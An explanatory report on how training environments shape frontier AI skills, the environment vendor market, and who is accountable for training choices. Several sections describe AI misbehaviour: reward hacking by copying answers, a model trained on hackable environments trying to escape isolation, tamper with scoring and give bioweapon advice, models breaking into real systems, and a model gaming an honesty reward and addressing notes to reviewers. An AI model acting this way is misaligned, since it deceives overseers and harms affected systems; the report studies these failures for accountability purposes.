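# Who decides which skills frontier AI models are trained on, and who answers for it

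## How training environments give a model its skills

Training environments are simulated settings in which an AI model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use them to teach skills to frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose AI systems. These skills range from repairing software and building spreadsheets to choosing medical tests for a patient. Every developer has limited computing power, so using more of it to train a model on one kind of work leaves less for the others. The choice of environments therefore helps determine which skills models learn first.

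The method spread quickly. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and developers have widened the range of tasks since. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a study of the field with the research group Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people at frontier companies, smaller AI developers and environment vendors, the outside firms that build and sell environments. The study does not name the interviewees, and the vendors profit when the market grows, so the prices and forecasts they gave are insiders' estimates.

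### From predicting text to practising tasks

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pre-training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token more accurately across a vast body of text. After pre-training, the model contains a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any document, but it follows instructions unreliably and performs badly on long tasks in unfamiliar programs.

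Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good examples that the developer has collected. In another, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because nobody has to write out the ideal answer, reinforcement learning suits long tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to produce.

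The environment is the setting in which the model acts during reinforcement learning, such as a code repository or a copy of an office program. It determines which actions the model can take and what happens after each one. A task is one assignment inside the environment. It consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or AI judge that scores an attempt. People in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely, as Barber and Denain note, and vendors often sell the two together.

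### One training step, with numbers

Suppose the environment is a copy of a software project that contains a bug. The instruction is to fix the bug. The grader runs the project's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The model tries eight times from the same starting point. It picks each token partly by chance, so the attempts differ, and two succeed while six fail.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It computes an advantage, a number for how far the attempt beat or missed the group's average:

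advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean here is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the token choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. One adjustment changes little, so developers repeat the step across thousands of tasks.

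Other results from eight attempts give other advantages:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

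Training strongly reinforces a success when most other attempts at the task fail. When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even though the developer has paid for eight attempts. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the formula doesn't divide zero by zero in these cases.)

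Task builders therefore care a great deal about difficulty. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The groups of attempts are large because a small group would usually contain no successes. At a success rate of 2%, eight attempts will all fail about 85% of the time, compared with about 27% for 64 attempts and about 8% for 128.

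Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, reproduced the problem on a small scale. They rewarded small open models for producing one exact film quotation, with no credit for near misses. A model that already produced the quotation in about 3.5% of samples made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started near 0.5% never learned it. Because those two models also differ in size, the researchers provided a cleaner comparison by changing the starting odds within the same models. Versions they primed with the quotation learned it quickly, while versions in which they suppressed it learned nothing.

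Clay and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, if the grader scores near misses by how close they come. A developer that wants a skill its model lacks altogether therefore needs more than a pass-or-fail test. It can build a grader that gives partial credit, supply easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones, or start with examples to imitate. All of these take money and expert time, so the cheapest skill to add next is one the model can almost manage already.

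### What the environments contain

Barber and Denain's examples include a clone of Airbnb, in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates and the grader checks the answer. In an imitation of Excel, the model has to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution. One such office program can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold a single task each, because setting up another repository takes little work.

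Mathematics and coding came first. Mathematical problems need little or no simulated setting, only answers that a program can verify, and code comes with tests. Programmers have also made a huge amount of material public. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how SWE-rebench, a public benchmark project, turned that material into tasks. Its pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change, every such test passed afterwards, and the change broke nothing that had worked. After some further filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the starting number. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

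Office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief, was the main growth area when Barber and Denain did their interviews. One vendor's founder explained that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking, and a vendor's founder said mathematical tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. Coding remained in heavy demand, and its tasks had grown from single bug fixes towards a programmer's whole working day, including using the project tracker.

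By autumn 2026, vendors were selling environments for narrower professions. Halluminate, a nine-person firm that specialises in finance, tests models on simulated work and builds environments around their failures. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes one test task, which asked for revisions to a contract document based on 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal changed along the way, and the model had to apply the latest instructions while leaving other provisions alone. Seven frontier models attempted the full set of 88 tasks, and the best average score was 51%.

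At Alterra Labs, a New York vendor, a simulated medical case might require the model to decide which tests to order for a patient. Clinicians judge the decision, and the company turns their judgments into scoring criteria and rewards (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*). Doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a patient needed a scan, whereas a software test settles whether a program runs. When doctors disagree, the people who write the scoring criteria also decide which style of medicine the training will reinforce.

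Every grader is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes earn a high score without doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. People do the same thing: a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will soon find some of them hanging up on difficult callers. In the bug-fixing example, the copied project might still contain later saved versions of the code that include the real fix. A model that looks up the fix and copies it passes the tests, scores 1 and receives the same +1.73 as a model that repairs the bug itself, so the training makes copying more likely next time.

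Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the preceding year. A grader is rarely robust on the first try, and one founder described many rounds of checking. A researcher at an AI developer also complained to Barber and Denain about the many hastily built website clones that are too buggy to be useful.

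### The environment mix

A developer trains one model on many kinds of environment. The environment mix is the share of training given to each kind. These shares depend on whether one measures training by tasks, attempts or compute (the computing power used).

In a hypothetical training run of 1,000 tasks, 50 (5%) are in biology. The model attempts each biology task 32 times and every other task eight times, so biology accounts for 1,600 of 9,200 attempts, or about 17%. If each biology attempt also runs five times as long as the others and uses five times the compute, biology takes up about 51% of the compute. Counting tasks would therefore greatly understate how much of the run's compute went to biology.

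Developers commonly sample some tasks more than others. Kourabi and Patel point out that harder tasks generally need more attempts, because each attempt is another chance at a success from which the model can learn. But the number of attempts can be a misleading measure of how much a domain shapes the model, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same score. A domain full of impossible tasks could take up a large share of a training run and barely change the finished model.

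The mix of tasks also changes during training. One person told Barber and Denain that a good set might combine tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves, it becomes able to solve some of the 0% tasks, and a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Newer models also need harder tasks. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that his firm's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful, according to Shao. A single percentage for "coding" or "medicine" would therefore describe the mix at one point in a training run, and a reader would need to know which point and what unit the percentage is based on.

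### Prices and the growth of the market

The interviewees estimated that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though an especially complex software task can in rare cases reach $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, while one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and more if the buyer wants exclusive use. At the usual task prices, $500,000 would buy 250 to 2,500 tasks.

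Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment vendor, that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. That is twelve times the price of a $200 task, so if a cheap task has a faulty grader, the developer loses far more in compute than it saved on the purchase. Mechanize benefits from arguments for expensive tasks, but even a quarter of its estimate would be three times the price of the cheapest tasks.

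In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 firms founded to sell environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. In July Mercor, which began as a hiring tool and now supplies AI developers with experts, tasks and environments, bought the environment builder Deeptune. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor's annualised revenue, which projects a recent pace over a full year, had reached $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion the year before. Mercor took in $614 million during the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document described by the news site The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*.

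In November Mercor announced a funding round of $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), lists more environments among the uses for the money in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, though the round also let employees sell shares. Four smaller vendors raised a combined $98.5 million. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), Halluminate raised $30 million in October, Plato raised $16 million the same month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*), and Alterra raised $12.5 million in November. Not everyone expects the boom to last. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that these firms have any durable advantage over one another.

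How much developers spend on environments in total is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, though it may not have committed to that amount. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a far lower estimate. It puts the contracts Anthropic signed in 2025 with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three to five times into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. Wing has a stake in the market as an investor in Bespoke Labs. The venture capitalist Brian Zhan, who also has a stake in the market, said in his 2026 conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, that frontier companies are "budgeting billions", but he gave no breakdown.

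Later figures do not separate spending on environments from spending on other services. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a November 2026 Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but it gives no separate estimate for environments. Mercor's revenue likewise covers everything the company sells.

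On any of these estimates, environments cost far less than the computers that run them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A year at that rate would be about forty times the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments. Much of that compute serves customers rather than training, but tasks and graders bought with a fairly small budget still shape what a much larger training budget is used to teach.

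People, rather than the algorithm or the hardware, decide whether a model practises spreadsheets before medical records, or attempts one kind of task four times as often as another. They choose the domains, commission the tasks, approve the graders and set the number of attempts. These choices make up the environment mix, and they raise the question of who makes them and to whom those people answer.

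## What it means to decide a model's skills, and to be accountable for them

Many people can affect a model's mix of training environments, from the engineer who repairs a grader to the executive who signs the budget. Identifying which of them decided that the model would learn a skill requires a definition of a priority and a test for whether someone set it. Whether anyone has to answer for the choice is a separate question, because people can make decisions without having to explain them to anyone.

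### Three ways to read a priority

A capability priority is a skill that a developer puts ahead of others in its goals, spending or training time. An outsider can look for one in the developer's stated goals, in how it uses its money and computing power, or in what the finished model does well, but these can point to different skills.

Suppose a developer announces medicine as its main goal for the year. It spends $6 million on medical tasks and $4 million on coding tasks, because doctors have to write the medical scoring criteria and their time is expensive. Training then uses 15% of the compute on medicine and 60% on coding. When the company tests the finished model, the largest improvement is in finding security holes in software, for which it bought no tasks. Someone judging the company's priority by its announcement or its spending would say medicine. Someone judging by compute would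 say coding, and someone judging by the finished model's abilities might say security.

Stated goals are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to adjust for an audience. A company has reason to talk about curing diseases and to keep quiet about a skill it hopes to develop before its competitors. Spending is harder to fake, though high spending may only mean that a skill is expensive to teach.

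Training time is the measure closest to the decision, because somebody had to set the number of tasks and attempts. But we also need to know what the training rewarded. After early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic added several environments that penalised the model for giving itself extra access to a computer system or for destroying things to get around an obstacle. A count of attempts alone would show more training on system access, even though the aim was to make the model give itself extra access less often.

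A finished model's strengths are the weakest evidence of what anyone intended. A large gain may reflect a good starting point, or it may be a by-product skill, meaning one gained from training aimed at something else. The skill matters just as much to people whose jobs or computer networks the model affects, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Who effectively decides

Four questions help to show whether a person or organisation decides that a model will learn a skill:

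- Can they start training on it?
- Can they stop that training?
- Do they set its weight in the environment mix?
- Would the result have been different without them?

Suppose a bank tells a developer that it would pay for a model that handles loan paperwork. A vendor builds 400 tasks, and a researcher adds them to the next training run. The head of post-training raises the tasks' share of training attempts from 2% to 10%. The chief executive approves the budget without looking at the mix of tasks.

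The researcher could start the training, but the head of post-training set its weight and could have stopped it. The chief executive could have stopped it too, though that power is of little use if she never learns what is in the training mix. The bank had none of these powers, but it still made a difference if the developer would have ignored loan paperwork without its offer. The vendor also made a difference if nobody else could have built the tasks. The first three questions are about authority, and the last is about influence. The head of post-training had both and is the best candidate for the person who decided.

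The last question causes problems when someone else would have done the same thing. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adjusts the test so that an action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other action been enough to produce it. Under this test, if two researchers separately add the same loan tasks, each researcher's action counts as a cause.

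Thompson also recommends describing the result precisely. Far fewer people caused "this model practised loan paperwork five times as much as planned" than caused "AI became good at loan paperwork", which has thousands of causes and would probably have happened whatever one company did.

### What accountability requires

In ordinary speech, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether accountability existed. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained that its policymaking had outgrown the arrangements for holding it to account.

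Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the party the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements does not count as accountability.

Suppose a head of post-training triples the share of biology tasks in a model's training. She is accountable to the company's board if it can require her to explain why, question her reasons, conclude that she made a mistake and remove her. Writing a blog post about the change and ignoring the replies would inform her readers without making her accountable to them.

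Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines. Bad publicity damaged the career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism. The forum can also leave others to impose the consequences. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a problem and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

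Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum: political bodies, courts, administrative inspectors and auditors, professional peers, and social groups such as charities and customers. An actor may face several forums at once, each with its own standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A regulator might ask the head of post-training whether the biology tasks are dangerous, while doctors ask whether the tasks' graders reward good medicine. Bovens doubts that interest groups and public panels are full forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

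Several related ideas overlap with accountability:

| Idea | Example | What separates it from accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A developer publishes its environment mix | No particular forum has to examine the mix, and the developer need not answer questions |
| Responsibility | A researcher's careless grader teaches a model to cheat | The researcher is at fault even if nobody can call her to explain |
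| Legal liability | A developer has to pay for damage its model caused | The law covers only some conduct, and a settlement can bring payment without an explanation |
| Audit | An outside firm checks a sample of graders | The auditor may have no way to make the developer act on its findings |
| Public participation | A citizens' panel ranks the skills it wants | The panel gives its views before the decision and may have no power to judge it afterwards |

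Liability and audit come closest to accountability. Bovens counts courts as forums and regards legal accountability as the clearest type because statutes and precedents spell out the standards. An audit becomes part of an accountability relationship when the company has to respond to the auditor and somebody with power can act on the report. Someone can also be accountable without being responsible. For example, a minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake that a junior official made without the minister's knowledge.

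People can have some control over which skills a model is trained on without being accountable for them. For example, a customer who offers $10 million for better accounting skills may change the mix of skills in training, but nobody has to justify the change.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, whose duty to explain themselves usually comes from law or elections. An AI company can object that it owes the public no account of its product plans, just as a carmaker need not justify building vans before sports cars. Bovens's definition helps establish whether a company has such a duty, but not whether it should have one. That depends on how much the company's choices affect people who never agreed to them.

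### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible for it. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Bovens points out that the problem gets worse over time, because people inherit rules from their predecessors and often leave before anyone sees how their own ideas worked out.

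An error at Anthropic shows how the problem might arise in training. The company tries to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because scoring that reasoning could teach the model to hide it. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to graders in about 8% of the attempts used to train Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models.

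Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers an explanation that the AI safety organisation itself calls wild speculation. Many groups may have been building environments in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, with nobody responsible for checking all the environments for it. Redwood suggests that looking at 100 random samples would probably have caught the fault. The arithmetic supports this, because if 8% of attempts have a fault, the chance of finding none in 100 random ones is about 0.02% (0.92 to the power of 100), although the person checking would still have to recognise it.

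Bovens lists four ways a forum can hold an organisation to account when many people contributed to what it did (the problem of "many hands"). It can treat the whole organisation as a single actor, so it need not work out who did what. It can question the person at the top, who then questions those below. It can hold every member answerable for everything, which is rarely fair outside a small committee. Or it can judge each person by their contribution, which is fairest but requires the most information.

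Thompson (1980) argues that blaming the top official or the whole group distorts the idea of responsibility, and that personal responsibility is a better approach. Philip Pettit, however, described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible.

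By 2017 Thompson accepted that an organisation can do more harm than its members can fairly be blamed for, even when all their mistakes are added together. He proposes appointing people in advance to find and correct weaknesses in the organisation's structure, so that everyone knows who must answer if this work is neglected. These overseers need both independence and an insider's detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine because much of that knowledge comes from colleagues and friends. In Redwood's scenario, the missing overseer is whoever should have checked every environment before training began.

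### A hacking skill from coding practice

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at breaking into software. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's code into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team reran the experiment. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, according to the model's system card, so these numbers measure skill at one stage of an attack. An outside review by Epoch AI also found a major advance at that stage.

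Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access for defensive work, also credits the model's coding and reasoning. This is plausible, because a programmer has to understand a security flaw to repair it, and an attacker can use the same understanding. But this is the company's own account, and the coding tasks could have included some security work even if the model was not "explicitly" trained for it.

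On that account, people at Anthropic started the coding training, decided how much weight to give it and could have stopped it. With much less coding practice, the model would probably have been a worse hacker. So they chose the training that produced the hacking skill without choosing the skill itself. Once they knew about the skill, they also decided who could use the model.

Managers and the board could make the people who ran the training answer for it. Anthropic also said in April that it was discussing the model with US officials, but those discussions make the company accountable only if it has to answer the officials' questions and they can act if its answers are unsatisfactory. Publishing test results gives outsiders useful information but doesn't oblige the company to answer to them.

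The best argument for holding the company accountable is that it could see where its models' hacking skills were heading. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tracked these skills in AI since 2023, reports that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to sophisticated skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Thompson would not excuse an executive who failed to foresee the exact mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

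But the size and timing of the jump were much harder to predict. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. General training also improves many skills at once, so a developer that had to answer for every foreseeable by-product might have to answer for nearly everything its model can do.

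That objection is stronger against punishing a developer than against requiring it to explain itself. A forum can reasonably ask which side effects a developer expected from more coding practice, which it tested for, and when. Those questions are justified if the side effects were foreseeable, and after Mythos Preview, a developer that expands its coding training can hardly claim that it didn't foresee a rise in hacking ability. A penalty should require more, such as a neglected precaution. Anthropic's tests and restrictions count in its favour, although it admits in the system card that it did not know how much risk early versions posed when it began using them internally.

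### A bought environment that teaches cheating

Suppose a developer buys 500 accounting tasks from a vendor. The grader checks only whether the totals in a spreadsheet are correct, and a file left in the environment happens to contain the answers. The model learns to copy the totals instead of working them out, which neither company wanted.

Faulty training environments may also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its isolated computer and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model misbehaved less before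 this training. Because the experiment concentrated faulty environments, it does not show what one bad purchase would do in a large and otherwise sound mix.

The developer and the vendor both contributed to the cheating, the vendor through its mistake. But only the developer decided to train on the tasks, set their weight, and could start and stop the training.

They are accountable in different ways. The vendor has to answer to the developer if the contract lets the developer demand an explanation and withhold payment. Within the developer, a manager can question whoever approved the purchase. A customer who receives an invented balance sheet will complain to the developer, and may never learn that the vendor exists.

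The developer's best defence is that some faults are very hard to find. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, the monitoring reliably detected about 90% of them. The examples it missed included one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. Later in 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that its checks before release had given no warning of misconduct that serious. It also couldn't identify a single root cause. A developer in that position can sincerely say that it checked for faults and still didn't know about this one.

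But reward hacking is the kind of fault that Thompson expects a competent official to anticipate. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in its production mix for various defects in spring 2026, so no buyer can assume that a purchased grader works. The developer can also watch the model's attempts, which the vendor may never see. The developer is therefore the right party to answer to outsiders, even for a fault it did not create.

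The vendor should still answer to the developer, because it knows how it built the grader and can often repair it most easily. If only buyers bore the consequences, vendors would have less reason to test their work. This kind of fault is foreseeable, which is enough to require an explanation from both companies. The severity of the consequences should depend on what each company did to prevent the fault. A developer whose staff dismissed a warning has a much weaker defense than one whose tests found nothing.

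### One environment in three models

Suppose the vendor sells the same environment to three developers. The environment simulates an investment fund's accounts, and its grader wrongly accepts valuations that leave out a certain kind of debt. All three developers' models become better at fund accounting, but they also learn to leave out that debt.

The shared flaw matters because people may use one model to check another. If each model made this error independently in 5% of cases, all three would make it in 1 in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If training with the faulty grader made them fail in exactly the same cases, all three would be wrong in 1 in 20. Real models would fall somewhere in between because they start with different abilities and train on different mixes.

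Each developer decided what its own model would practise. None can excuse itself by pointing out that the other two bought the same environment, because its model would not have learned the flaw without that decision. But nobody decided that all three models should fail together. The vendor came closest, since it chose to sell the environment to all three developers, though it did not control how much each model trained on it.

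The company that knows most about the overlap therefore has the least control over training. A customer can complain to one developer, and that developer can question the vendor about their contract. Only a regulator or court that can summon all four companies can examine the shared failure as a whole.

The vendor knew that any defect in its grader would reach every buyer. A developer that buys without exclusive rights also knows that competitors may train on the same tasks, even if it does not know which competitors. Only the vendor has the full list of customers, which is a good reason to make it answer for the shared risk.

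A vendor that sells the same training environment to three developers can reasonably argue that it may end up with fewer defects than a private one, because three buyers are more likely than one to find a faulty grader. Exclusive environments also cost four to five times as much, according to Invisible Technologies, a company with an interest in selling them. If vendors faced heavy penalties for shared sales, they might stop offering them, and smaller developers would lose access to training that larger ones could still afford. A vendor with a dozen employees also cannot test how its tasks will affect models it has never seen.

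Foreseeability therefore supports a narrower obligation than responsibility for everything the three models do. The vendor could keep a record of its buyers, warn all of them when one reports a fault, and explain any delay. The developers would still be responsible for retesting their own models. To follow Thompson's advice, the companies would have to assign these jobs before the first sale, because after a failure each developer could truthfully say that it knew only about its own contract.

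## Decisions inside the AI company: executives, post-training teams and environment owners

Several groups within a developer contribute to the decision to train on an environment. Executives set an aim, research teams choose tests that measure progress towards it, staff build or order environments, reviewers check them, and someone sets how much each environment counts in training. Anthropic and OpenAI both described parts of this process in 2026, but mostly while explaining what had gone wrong, so outsiders know much more about how the two companies stop training than about how they choose what to train.

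### An automated researcher by March 2028

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream with chief executive Sam Altman that the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. By the following spring, OpenAI was calling the automated researcher its "North Star" and combining several strands of research to build it, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

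OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September that it had reached this goal on schedule. Fortune (2026) explains that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions.

OpenAI's goal of building an AI researcher is one of the clearest capability priorities visible to outsiders. Its leaders announced the goal, set a date for it and reported progress towards it. But the goal doesn't determine which tasks the model is trained on. A researcher has to write code, run experiments, find bugs and interpret results, and training on any of these would help. Much of that training would also help OpenAI sell a better programming assistant. OpenAI published detailed figures on how its researchers use AI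 agents, but not the share of training that goes to research tasks. The goal probably shifts the mix of training environments towards such tasks, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

OpenAI's reasons for the goal include cheaper AI for everyone and automated help with safety research. It also wrote that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". By then it had chosen the goal, set the date and reached the first milestone.

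### From the goal to the training run

The two companies have documented some of the steps that follow, and outsiders have to infer the others:

| Step | Who takes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Executives and senior scientists | Documented at OpenAI for the automated researcher |
| Choose the tests that measure progress | Probably research and post-training teams | Inferred. OpenAI lists writing evaluations as part of research, but not who picks the ones that count |
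| Build or order environments | "Environment owners" at Anthropic, and outside vendors | Documented, though not who assigns the work |
| Vet environments | Automated monitors, human reviewers and a quality team | Documented at Anthropic |
| Set the weights in the mix | Probably the leaders of post-training or of a particular run | Inferred |
| Stop an environment or a run | Safety, security and research teams at OpenAI, for urgent alerts | Partly documented. Anthropic has not named who ordered its stoppages |

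The choice of tests may matter more than the table suggests. Suppose one team measures progress towards an automated researcher by whether a model can reproduce published results, while another asks experts to judge the experiments it proposes. The first team will build training tasks with checkable answers, and the second will build tasks that need expensive human judgement. Their models will learn different skills first, and the executive who set the goal may never hear about the difference.

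Developers increasingly build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that this had recently grown substantially, and both Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs for it. Building in-house avoids paying a vendor's profit margin. It also makes sense where the developer has the best experts, as it does in AI research. A company with its own product can also use data from its users to create tasks, as Cursor can with its programming tool.

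Developers can also keep their training priorities confidential by building their own tasks. A vendor that receives an order for 500 chip design tasks learns what the developer wants its next model to do, and that vendor may also work for the developer's competitors. But building tasks in-house also hides those priorities from the public, regulators and the developer's customers. OpenAI has both expertise in AI research and a strong reason to keep that work secret, so the environments behind its most prominent goal are probably among those that outsiders know least about.

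Someone then has to check the work. If a model never solves a task, the task might be very hard or impossible. One way to find out which is to have a second person attempt it without seeing the answer. This takes skilled people's time, and one founder said the industry's main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up. Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2026.

Once the environments pass, somebody has to decide how much each one counts in training. Neither company has named that person in its accounts of training. OpenAI says only that people, rather than AI agents, set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. Its usage data are consistent with this, since high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. A specialist in one subject is unlikely to decide the mix alone, because more training on medicine means less on something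 else. This suggests that whoever runs post-training as a whole decides, but that is a guess based on how a sensible company would organise the work.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic published the fullest account of these controls on August 31, 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The account begins in February, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, when staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose instructions did mention one. The model was also adding many caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

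That was a success for the monitoring, which Anthropic had been building since it found, late in training an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model was prone to reward hacking. By spring 2026 the company was automatically reviewing every environment before and during training. But a person had to rule on each flagged environment, and staff were producing new environments faster than the system could vet them.

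Working harder may not fix this. Suppose staff finish 200 environments a week, the monitors flag 20 of them, and reviewers can settle 15. The backlog grows by five a week, reaching 50 flagged environments after ten weeks. If the company then stops adding new environments, the same reviewers can clear the backlog in less than four weeks.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, partly because it had also found the errors that exposed models' private reasoning to graders. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a specification that every environment and reward must meet. Environment owners used the time to test and repair their environments. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work. Each one had to pass a new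 certification before returning to training.

A decision about quality can also change which skills a model learns. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training environments are for office work, and reviewers remove 100 faulty environments, including 60 for office work. The share for office work falls from 20% to about 16% (140 of 900), although nobody decided that office work mattered less. Anthropic did not say which subjects its flagged environments covered, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

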